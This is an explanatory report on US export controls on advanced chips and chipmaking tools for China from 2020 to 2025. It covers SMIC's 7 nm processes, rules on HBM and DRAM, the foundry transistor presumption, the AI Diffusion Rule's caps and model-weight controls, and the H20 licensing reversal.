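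The controls on SMIC were much weaker. In early 2020 the Trump administration reportedly persuaded the Dutch government to withhold EUV machines that ASML was ready to ship. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, but with a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly anything except EUV equipment fits that description. Industry sources told CSIS that fabs sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of their tools when they move between 14 nm and 10 nm or below. The listing also covered only goods of American origin, and American toolmakers had factories in Singapore and Malaysia.

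Licensing officers often approved applications in which suppliers explained that SMIC could use the tools for older chips. Reuters counted 188 approvals for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. Officers began refusing most applications for SMIC's most advanced fabs only after August 2021.

### The mining chip and the phone

Outsiders disagreed about what SMIC was building. In March 2020, Gu (2020) wrote in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm* that reports of a 7 nm process were incorrect, and attributed them to SMIC's flattering comparisons of its new N+1 process with rivals' 7 nm. Two years later TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, bought a Bitcoin-mining machine from MinerVa and announced in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have made the machine's chip with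 7 nm technology.

The chip was only 19.3 square millimetres, and MinerVa said it had been in production since July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, called the process N+2, but TechInsights identified it as N+1. A mining chip is an easy test of a new process because it lacks the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor needs, and a small die is less likely to contain a defect. TechInsights' Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, expected SMIC's output to be very limited.

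Whether SMIC's process counted as 7 nm was open to question. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that its gates and wires were as far apart as in TSMC's 10 nm process, and its fins farther apart. But SMIC used shorter rows of circuits, 6 wiring tracks high instead of TSMC's 8.25 at 10 nm. This gave it 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. Because SMIC gained density through layout, it could print lines that were farther apart, and so easier to make, than those in TSMC's 7 nm process. Jones thought SMIC could tighten its lines to match TSMC's in 2023.

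Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on 29 August 2023, during a visit to China by the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. TechInsights opened one and found the Kirin 9000S, a 107-square-millimetre processor designed by HiSilicon. The company concluded from the spacing of the chip's gates, fins and wires that SMIC had made it on N+2, SMIC's second 7 nm process. The chip was 2 per cent larger than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a denser 5 nm process, so it probably holds fewer transistors.

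According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, N+2 was the first Chinese process without EUV on which the firm had found a complete phone processor, including memory cells. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) compare N+2 with its successor, N+3, in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* Their figures imply that N+2's gates are about 63 nm apart and its finest wires about 40 nm apart. SMIC could print the wires at that spacing by starting with a pattern of lines 80 nm apart and doubling its density once.

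Officials in Washington seemed unprepared. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, withheld comment until he knew more about the chip, and a group of Republicans in Congress wrote that they were "extremely troubled and perplexed". Three weeks after the launch, Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make such chips at scale. People who followed the industry had more warning. After the 2022 discovery, Clarke had written in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed observers fully expected it because they had long known of customers' designs for the process. Chinese executives were publicly discussing Huawei's new phone chip in July 2023.

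### Controls on the factories

The October 2022 rule restricted any fab in China that produced "advanced-node" chips, not only named companies. For processors, this meant chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. The transistor test covered all of SMIC's FinFET production, including the 14 nm line it had run since 2019.

Suppliers needed a licence to send anything under US jurisdiction, including spare parts, to a fab they knew to be of this kind, and their applications faced a presumption of denial. They also needed a licence for most goods if they did not know which node a fab ran. American citizens and residents could no longer support these fabs without permission, even when the goods involved were foreign.

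Much therefore depended on what the supplier knew. Most tools for 7 nm also work at 28 nm, and SMIC was expanding its 28 nm production. SemiAnalysis writers accused SMIC of buying tools for 28 nm and using them for 7 nm. Other industry sources told CSIS that rumours of whole machines being diverted were false and that only parts had been diverted, through third parties. Neither side offered proof. When a commenter raised the risk that foundries would resell production lines, BIS (2023) replied that toolmakers usually have staff on site.

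Lithography machines had a separate test. The control list covered scanners that could print features of 45 nm or less, but it calculated this with a k1 of 0.35. For an immersion scanner that gives 50 nm, so a machine that really prints 38 nm lines escaped. In October 2023 BIS changed k1 to 0.25, which gives about 36 nm and brings in every immersion scanner. Overlay then separated the restricted machines from the rest. The limit applies to "dedicated chuck overlay", the error when the same machine prints both patterns, and BIS set two bands:

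- At 1.50 nm or less, a scanner needed a licence for China, in line with a limit that the Netherlands had already adopted.
- Above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, BIS also claimed authority over foreign-made scanners that contained any American content at all, if they were going to an advanced-node fab and the exporting country had no equivalent control.

The second band targeted ASML's NXT:1980Di, an older immersion scanner that the Dutch limit did not cover. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, thought the band would cut off only a limited number of Chinese chipmakers, according to the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips (2023).

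Limiting overlay makes sense because multi-patterning depends on it, but Graphien notes that the overlay figure describes a machine operated in one particular way. A fab that keeps its critical wafers on a single NXT:1980Di, runs it slowly and measures often can match the results other fabs get from newer scanners. Graphien thought the 2023 limits would probably stop 7 nm production but leave 14 nm possible, which could be true only for fabs that did not already own the machines.

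By December 2024 BIS had found that Chinese buyers were still getting foreign-made tools that depended on American technology, so it wrote two new foreign direct product rules. One covered the most sensitive tools going to China or another arms-embargoed country, and the other covered a wider range of tools for 16 named organisations, including SMIC affiliates. A foreign tool now fell under US law if it contained even one chip made with American equipment, and BIS told exporters to presume that every chip was made that way. It exempted shipments from a list of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so the rules mainly affected tools from places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

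BIS also introduced controls aimed at multi-patterning. According to the law firm Covington, they cover software for designing chips with the technique, software that raises the productivity of DUV scanners, and technology that increases a scanner's output by more than 1 per cent.

### What China could buy before each deadline

Each restriction left something on sale, usually until a date known in advance:

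| Date | New restriction | What Chinese fabs could still buy or use |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Dutch block on EUV | All DUV scanners and other tools |
| December 2020 | SMIC on the Entity List | Nearly everything that was not EUV equipment |
| October 2022 | US licences for advanced-node fabs | Dutch and Japanese machines, Korean parts |
| July to September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch licensing | Dutch scanners already licensed, until 1 January 2024; the NXT:1980Di |
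| November 2023 | US overlay limit of 2.4 nm | The NXT:1980Di, for fabs making older chips |
| December 2024 | Foreign direct product rules for tools | Most newly covered tools until 31 December; tools already in Chinese warehouses |

Chinese firms used the time to buy more equipment. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The figures exclude components and spare parts, which South Korean firms were supplying in large quantities. Equipment makers had begun to call Chinese orders "non-market demand" because the customers were buying for strategic reasons rather than for profit.

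The warehouse exception came from BIS's definition of a transfer as a change in a tool's user or purpose. If a supplier had already shipped a tool to a Chinese warehouse for a particular fab, later moving it into that fab changed neither, so the new rules did not require a licence for the move.

One of CSIS's sources said that by the autumn of 2023 SMIC could process about 35,000 wafers a month with fin transistors and used roughly a third of that capacity for 7 nm. T.P. Huang, an independent analyst, estimated that by the end of the year SMIC would have legally acquired enough advanced DUV scanners to support more than 50,000 wafers a month. Other sources found this reasonable and expected SMIC to reach 50,000 by the end of 2024. China could not have equipped these fabs itself. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 per cent of the types of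 advanced equipment that a 7 nm fab needs.

### Judging the controls by the 7 nm chips

Chinese state media presented the Mate 60 Pro as proof that the sanctions had failed. That is a fair criticism of the December 2020 listing of SMIC, which was meant to keep the company from making chips at 10 nm and below. SMIC was selling such chips within about seven months. The phone is much weaker evidence about the 2022 and 2023 rules, because SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020 and had bought most of the necessary tools before October 2022. Japan's controls began about five weeks before the phone went on sale, and the Dutch controls began just after.

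Defenders reply that the controls were meant to limit scale and raise costs. That fits the EUV ban, since the Commerce Department argued in 2019, according to Graphien, that EUV made 7 nm possible in volume. It fits the October 2022 rule poorly. According to CSIS, that rule was meant to push Chinese manufacturing back to a level before 14 nm by cutting off parts, maintenance and advice, but SMIC's best process improved instead. Stricter treatment could do damage, at least for a time. The memory maker YMTC had to drop plans for its most advanced product after an almost complete export ban in December 2022.

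The evidence from 2023 on SMIC's production scale is mixed. CSIS's sources put its 7 nm yield at roughly 50 per cent, while other CSIS analysis mentioned figures as low as 15 per cent. TSMC had reached 76 per cent on its early 7 nm production in 2017. SMIC could make about 38 million phone chips a year from a third of 35,000 wafers a month, assuming about 550 chips per wafer and a 50 per cent yield. Huawei reportedly hoped to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC chips. This left SMIC short of Huawei's needs, but more machines or better yields could close the gap.

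AI chips are harder to make without defects because they are much larger. In the simplest model of random defects, a 50 per cent yield on a 107-square-millimetre die implies that only about one in 200 dies the size of Nvidia's H100 would be flawless. Makers can still use many flawed chips by switching off the faulty parts, so the share of usable chips would be higher. Still, CSIS's suggestion that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year from 35,000 wafers a month looks optimistic. At the H100's size, SMIC would need about 24 good chips from each wafer, out of roughly 63. If it could not use flawed chips, it would have to cut its defects by more than four-fifths.

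Cost is less of a barrier to 7 nm production at SMIC than scale. At the $10,000 a wafer that Apple paid TSMC for 7 nm, the entire output of a fab making 35,000 wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year. The Chinese government could afford that, since it has put more than $100 billion into the chip industry. It is harder to make up for the scanners that nobody may sell to SMIC, and every extra pass takes up time on the scanners it already has.

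Chinese buyers felt a shortage of computing power. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that in May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the company's "most severe problem". His complaint covers both imported and domestic chips, so it can't show how much of the shortage came from the controls on Chinese fabs and how much from the limits on Nvidia.

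## December 2024 to January 2025: limits on memory, foundry orders and national totals

The rules of 2022 and 2023 limited the finished chips China could buy and the tools its fabs could import. A Chinese chip designer could still buy memory from South Korea, order processors from TSMC if it hid what they were, or use chips in another country's data centre. Between 2 December 2024 and 16 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, BIS issued rules with three new kinds of threshold to close these routes.

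### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM because Chinese firms made hardly any. The December 2024 rule added paragraph c to entry 3A090. Paragraph c covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" (a stack's bandwidth divided by the area it covers) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

Each of the H100's five stacks supplies about 670 GB/s from an area of roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 6. The RTX 4090 uses ordinary graphics memory instead. Each of its 12 memory chips supplies 84 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimetres, a density of 0.5. The limit of 2 falls in the wide gap between the two types. According to BIS, it covered every HBM stack then in production, and typical figures for each generation bear this out:

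| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110–121 | About 7 |
| HBM3E | About 1,200 | 110–121 | 10–11 |

BIS limited memory bandwidth density rather than bandwidth for much the same reason it added performance density in 2023. A designer could have avoided a limit on bandwidth per stack by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

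The control applies only to memory sold on its own. Once a packager has mounted HBM beside a processor, the export limits on processors determine whether the product needs a licence. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 in China with HBM that provides 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth, while Samsung could not sell the same kind of stack to Huawei. BIS was trying to slow China's production of AI chips, and the rule did little to limit Chinese buyers' access to fast memory in imported chips.

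The foreign direct product rule also brings South Korean HBM under US law. BIS applied a presumption of denial to Chinese buyers and a presumption of approval to non-Chinese companies that needed HBM at their sites in China. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply, which gave Chinese customers four more weeks to buy.

BIS also created a licence exception for stacks with a density below 3.3, in practice HBM2. It let American and allied companies keep using packaging plants in China, under conditions meant to stop the memory from being diverted. The supplier must sell directly to the chip's designer and ship directly to the packaging plant, and the finished chip must generally fall below the 3A090 limits. If the plant belongs to a company from outside the United States and allied countries, it must send the finished chips back to the supplier, which counts the stacks inside them. A discrepancy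 of more than 1 per cent halts further shipments until the supplier explains it or reports it to BIS.

### What counts as advanced DRAM

HBM is a stack of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. Since October 2022 suppliers had needed a licence to equip Chinese fabs that made DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. BIS decided this threshold was too easy to get around. A fab could fit more memory into the same area without reducing the half-pitch, by using a more compact cell layout or by stacking chips.

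The December rule replaced the 18 nm half-pitch limit for DRAM with two new limits. DRAM now counted as advanced if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell-area limit follows from the old one. A modern DRAM cell stores one bit and typically covers six times the square of the half-pitch. At 18 nm that is 6 × 18², or 1,944 square nanometres (0.00194 square micrometres). A chip covered entirely by cells of that size would hold about 0.51 gigabits per square millimetre. The density limit is a little over half of that, since a chip also needs circuits to read and write the cells.

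BIS found within six weeks that its December definition had accidentally changed which fabs the controls affected, although it had written in December that it intended no such change. It had taken its figures from an industry roadmap, and the DRAM that manufacturers sold as 18 nm had larger cells than the roadmap's model. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, which by the same formula corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm, and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS acknowledged that this extended the controls to DRAM plants that the December definition had missed. It did not name them, but the memory maker CXMT is the obvious candidate.

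The January rule added a third test, which DRAM meets if a die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between stacked chips. HBM needs thousands of them, so the test can identify a die intended for HBM before it is stacked. Finished stacks usually exceed the density limit anyway, because BIS divides the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint. A stack of eight old dies, each with 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre, would have a density of 0.8, four times the limit.

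### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

In October 2024, four years after TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI accelerator, and found a processor die that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the US government. It also stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, along with 15 other organisations in China and Singapore.

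Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis later put the number at about 2.9 million. Neither figure comes from published production records. The 910B uses one die and its successor, the 910C, uses two, so Huawei had enough for between 1 million and 1.45 million 910Cs if none failed in packaging.

The die measures about 665 square millimetres, so a wafer holds roughly 80, and 2 million dies would take 25,000 wafers even if every die worked. By CSIS's figures, SMIC was processing nearly 12,000 wafers a month at 7 nm in autumn 2023. At that rate, the order would have taken SMIC's entire 7 nm capacity for at least two months, and far longer at the yields SMIC was then achieving on large dies.

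The chip's performance also brought it under the controls. The 910B performs about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,100. TSMC would have needed a licence to make it for any Chinese customer, whether or not Huawei was involved.

BIS now listed several reasons why its 2023 guidance to foundries, with its threshold of 50 billion transistors, was inadequate:

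- Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the 3A090 limits, and the guidance gave foundries no help with those.
- A customer can order a die just under the threshold and have a separate packager build it into something larger.
- Contracts can bar a foundry from examining a customer's design files.

A foundry knows which process it used, and it can work out with the packager roughly how many transistors the finished product contains. BIS based the new rule on those two facts.

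### The foundry presumption

Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packagers have had to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip under paragraph a of 3A090. The presumption covers nearly every modern processor, including those in phones. It binds only foundries and packagers, so a designer such as Nvidia still classifies its finished products by TPP and performance density.

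A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **The designer vouches for the chip.** BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. A data sheet from one of them showing that the chip is below the limits is enough. BIS also accepted data sheets from "authorized" designers, which had to be based in Taiwan or one of several dozen friendly countries, have no parent company in an arms-embargoed country, and let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter.
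- **The foundry packages the chip itself** outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product is below a transistor limit.
- **An approved packager gives the same attestation.** BIS listed 24, among them Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

The first route expired on 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer counted as authorized only if it had applied for a place on the approved list, and then for no more than 180 days. BIS tightened the foundry rule again later in 2026.

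Chinese designers can't use the first route, so their chips have to stay below the transistor limit, as many ordinary products do. In May 2025, for example, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi launched a processor with 19 billion transistors that TSMC had made on a 3 nm process.

The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order. A foundry estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the highest density the process allows. TSMC's 7 nm process allows 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so TSMC would have estimated about 60 billion for Huawei's die, twice the 30 billion limit. It would then have had to apply for a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

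A front company in Taiwan or an allied country would have been harder to catch, because it could pose as an authorized designer and supply a false data sheet. BIS tried to reduce this risk by requiring foundries to complete a vetting form for such customers. The form covers, for example, whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has given a freight forwarder as the final destination.

### Transistor limits with dates

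The limit for attestations is 30 billion transistors in the finished package, counting every advanced logic die in it. A package without HBM gets a higher limit that rises over time:

| Date of export | Limit without HBM | Limit with HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 35 billion | 30 billion |
| 2028 | No separate figure | 30 billion |
| 2029 onwards | 40 billion | 30 billion |

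Few limits in the chip controls rise automatically. The TPP limit of 4,800, for example, changes only if BIS writes a new rule. Ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed transistor limit would gradually have caught phone and laptop chips that have nothing to do with data centres. Only packages without HBM get the increases, presumably because memory separates these chips from data-centre chips fairly well.

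The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake. BIS applied the 35 billion limit to exports "completed in 2027" and the 40 billion limit to those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, the limit falls back to 30 billion in 2028, but BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last until 2029. Under another paragraph of the same note, foundries are to presume that a chip is controlled if its package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but BIS's own explanation states the opposite.

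Multiplying area by maximum density overstates the transistor count, since real chips are never that dense throughout. The method is good enough for a foundry whose result is well under the limit. For borderline cases, BIS also lets foundries estimate the count from the design file with standard checking software.

Transistor count is a rough proxy for the performance limits it helps enforce. The H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and 80 billion transistors. At the same ratio, a chip with 30 billion would reach about 5,900, well above the 4,800 threshold. Such a chip would still need a licence, because the attestation removes only the presumption, but a foundry would have less reason to suspect a customer who lied. Anyone using this gap would get smaller chips than Huawei got from TSMC and would need more of them.

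### Caps for countries and companies

On 13 January 2025, BIS announced the broadest of the new measures, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence for data-centre chips going anywhere in the world, then exempted or limited buyers according to where they were based.

Buyers from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could use an exception and faced no cap within those countries. The presumption of denial continued for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Everyone else faced limits on aggregate TPP, the total TPP of all the chips involved. The text of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, sets the following limits. The last column converts them into H100s.

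| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country that has given the US government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
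| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS presumed approval for a country's licence applications until the country reached its cap, and denied them afterwards. Small purchases under the first limit and chips for approved companies did not count towards the cap. An approved company, called a "national validated end user", could be from any country not under an arms embargo, but it had to meet strict security standards and apply separately for each country where it wanted to build.

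American and partner-country firms could instead become "universal validated end users" and build almost anywhere with a single authorisation. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American firms also had to keep at least half in the United States. A firm with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could therefore install 70,000 in Malaysia, for example, which was more than the combined cap for all ordinary buyers there.

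BIS set the country caps for three years to give the industry predictability, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). But a fixed cap allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip grows more than fourfold in three years. A country that used its whole allowance on the B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, could buy only about 14,000. BIS did let the limits for approved companies grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027.

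### Model weights

The same rule created the first American export control on AI models. Limits on chips achieve little if someone can send a trained model's weights abroad over the internet. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set the threshold at 10²⁶ total training operations. Firms from the United States and partner countries could still store such weights in most of the world if they met security conditions, but BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for users from other countries.

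Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. Closed models less capable than the best open one were also exempt, even if their training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone released a better open model, without any action by BIS.

If chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed in training, a buyer with 1,700 H100s, one year's allowance without a licence, would need almost five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the weight threshold. A country's full allowance of 50,000 would need about two months if the chips were all in one cluster. The caps alone would not have stopped a country from training a model at the threshold, but they would have kept it well behind the leaders. By late 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. BIS also barred approved companies from training controlled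 models outside the partner countries without permission.

### Arguments over the rule

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI. BIS also wanted to curb diversion. Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres in third countries, and a cap would limit how much computing power they could get through any one country. The caps also gave Washington bargaining power, because assurances could double a country's allowance.

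American technology companies objected strongly. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) notes that BIS went ahead despite their warnings that the rule would disrupt and harm US firms. Nvidia called the rule misguided. The list of partners also caused resentment abroad, because it included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, a NATO ally, faced a cap, as did Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore.

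Critics also argued that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Chinese ones. This risk depended on how soon China would have chips to export. In early 2025 China could not meet its own demand, so American firms would have lost sales under the caps without Chinese firms gaining many. The risk was greater over the rule's three years, particularly because the country caps did not grow. Most countries would never have come near 50,000 H100s, so the caps mattered mainly to the few planning very large data centres. The United Arab Emirates, for example, was reportedly discussing imports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year with the Trump administration in May 2025.

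That month, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025) dates the announcement to 12 May, three days before compliance was due to begin. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until 2026.

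The caps and the control on model weights therefore never took effect. The HBM limit and the foundry presumption stayed in force, although BIS had written the foundry rule to work alongside the worldwide licence requirement, which it no longer enforced.

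## 2025: limits on memory bandwidth and the reversal on the H20

The rules of December 2024 and January 2025 still allowed the H20 to be sold in China without a licence, and demand for it rose early in 2025 as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models. In April the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, more than all the H20s already in China. On 9 April the US government began requiring a licence to export the chip to China, without publishing a rule.

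### Letters and unpublished limits

BIS can require a licence for a particular product by sending the seller an "is-informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, so customers have no time to stock up the way Chinese buyers did before the controls on HBM. The government had used the same method for the A100 and H100 in August 2022. This time both Nvidia and AMD received letters, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

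In a securities filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20, or any other chip matching its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", to China and other arms-embargoed countries or to companies based in them. The government told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Data Center Dynamics, the press had reported days earlier that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Donald Trump's Florida club.

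The figures came out through Intel, which told Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it reached any one of three limits. The Financial Times reported them, and investingLive and The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025) carried summaries. The H20's links are added up here as in the 2022 rule, with 900 GB/s of NVLink and 128 GB/s of PCIe:

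| Measure | Reported limit (GB/s) | H20 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Input and output | 1,100 | 1,028 |
| Both together | 1,700 | 5,028 |

The H20 was therefore far over two of the limits and slightly under the third. The memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s was also low for the time. It was only about two-thirds of the A100's bandwidth, whereas the TPP limit was just below the A100's score. A chip at the memory limit could generate at most 20 tokens a second for one user of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples, compared with 57 for the H20.

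Nvidia's description suggests a limit at the H20's own bandwidth, which would be much looser than Intel's figures. But Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, suggests that Intel's lower figures are closer to the actual limit. It used graphics memory instead of HBM, and Reuters put its memory bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s. As with the H20's TPP, Nvidia seems to have designed the chip to fall just short of a threshold, although BIS had not published this one.

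The letters were expensive for both companies. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and eventually recorded $4.5 billion. In the same quarter it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of its revenue that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). AMD expected charges of up to $800 million on the MI308, its equivalent chip for China (AMD, 2025). It recorded about that much in the second quarter, when it reported an operating loss of $134 million (AMD, 2025).

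### Why memory became the contested measure

BIS had aimed the 2023 limits at training, but by 2025 developers also relied on inference to build models. They used it in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good attempts at problems, and to write synthetic text for training later models. "Reasoning" models such as DeepSeek's R1 also give better results with more computation at the time of use, because they produce long chains of working before they answer. All of this work consists of generating tokens, so it depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

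The Institute for Progress argued that the controls did not yet account for this change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, made the same case in a letter to the Commerce Department that month. The Institute cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that the H20 was about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is higher by almost exactly the same proportion, so the estimate holds only when memory bandwidth limits speed.

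The Institute suggested two ways to close the gap. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip if the HBM packaged with it would need a licence when sold alone, or it could add memory bandwidth to its existing measures. The first would have been simple, since BIS had already defined the memory it controlled. The second would have let BIS adjust the limit as chips improved, and the April letters reportedly took this approach.

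The legal basis for the letters was the 2022 controls on uses, which require an exporter to get a licence even for a chip below the performance limits if it is going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit easily into the space. To avoid building a supercomputer, the three Chinese buyers would have had to divide their order among almost 500 clusters. The Institute used Nvidia's figure for a shortened number format that keeps 19 of the 32 bits. At the H20's true 32-bit speed, the limit would be about 4,500 chips and the buyers would have needed nearly 300 clusters, which is still implausible.

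The evidence that a buyer had already broken the rule was weaker. The Institute pointed to Tencent, whose Hunyuan-Large model would have taken four to nine months to train on 2,700 H20s. But the Tencent document that mentioned H20s covered only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. The Institute later wrote that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule, but Nvidia's filing describes only a risk.

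### Licences in exchange for revenue

The restriction lasted about three months in its strict form. Washington and Beijing were negotiating over tariffs at the time, and export controls became part of the bargaining. In May BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It withdrew that requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Service also cites reports that BIS held back other controls during the talks.

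In mid-July Nvidia and AMD announced that the government would let them resume sales of the H20 and MI308. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) attributes the change to intense lobbying by Huang, who had recently held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, played down the change, saying that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, and Trump called the H20 "obsolete", according to Fortune (2025). BIS did not withdraw the letters, so the chips still needed licences, but it was now willing to grant them.

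In return for export licences, the companies agreed on 6 August to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales, and BIS issued the licences two days later, according to the Tax Policy Center (2025), a Washington research group. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* found no precedent for charging an export fee. The US State Department does charge arms makers for registration, but under a specific law and at rates unrelated to the value of their exports.

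Critics raised two main legal objections. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The first objection is stronger for the H20, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship them to China without bringing them into an American state. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the constitutional ban covers such goods.

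The administration announced the deal before settling whether it was legal. The White House spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, said its legality was "still being ironed out", Tom's Hardware reported. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not mention the payment. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in late August, the finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials expected the 15 per cent payment but had published no regulation requiring it. She said Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the licences.

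### Beijing discourages purchases

By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China. On 31 July the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over whether the H20 contained features for tracking the chip or shutting it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. The question had some basis in American policy debates, because members of Congress had introduced bills to require security mechanisms in exported chips, and the Institute for Progress had recommended location checks to catch smugglers. In August the Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September they effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D.

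China's antitrust regulator also put pressure on Nvidia. In 2020 it had approved Nvidia's purchase of the network-equipment maker Mellanox on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. On 15 September 2025 it published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken this condition by selling chips in China that were degraded to comply with US export controls. Nvidia (2026) later told investors that it could not offer a competitive data-centre chip that both governments would approve.

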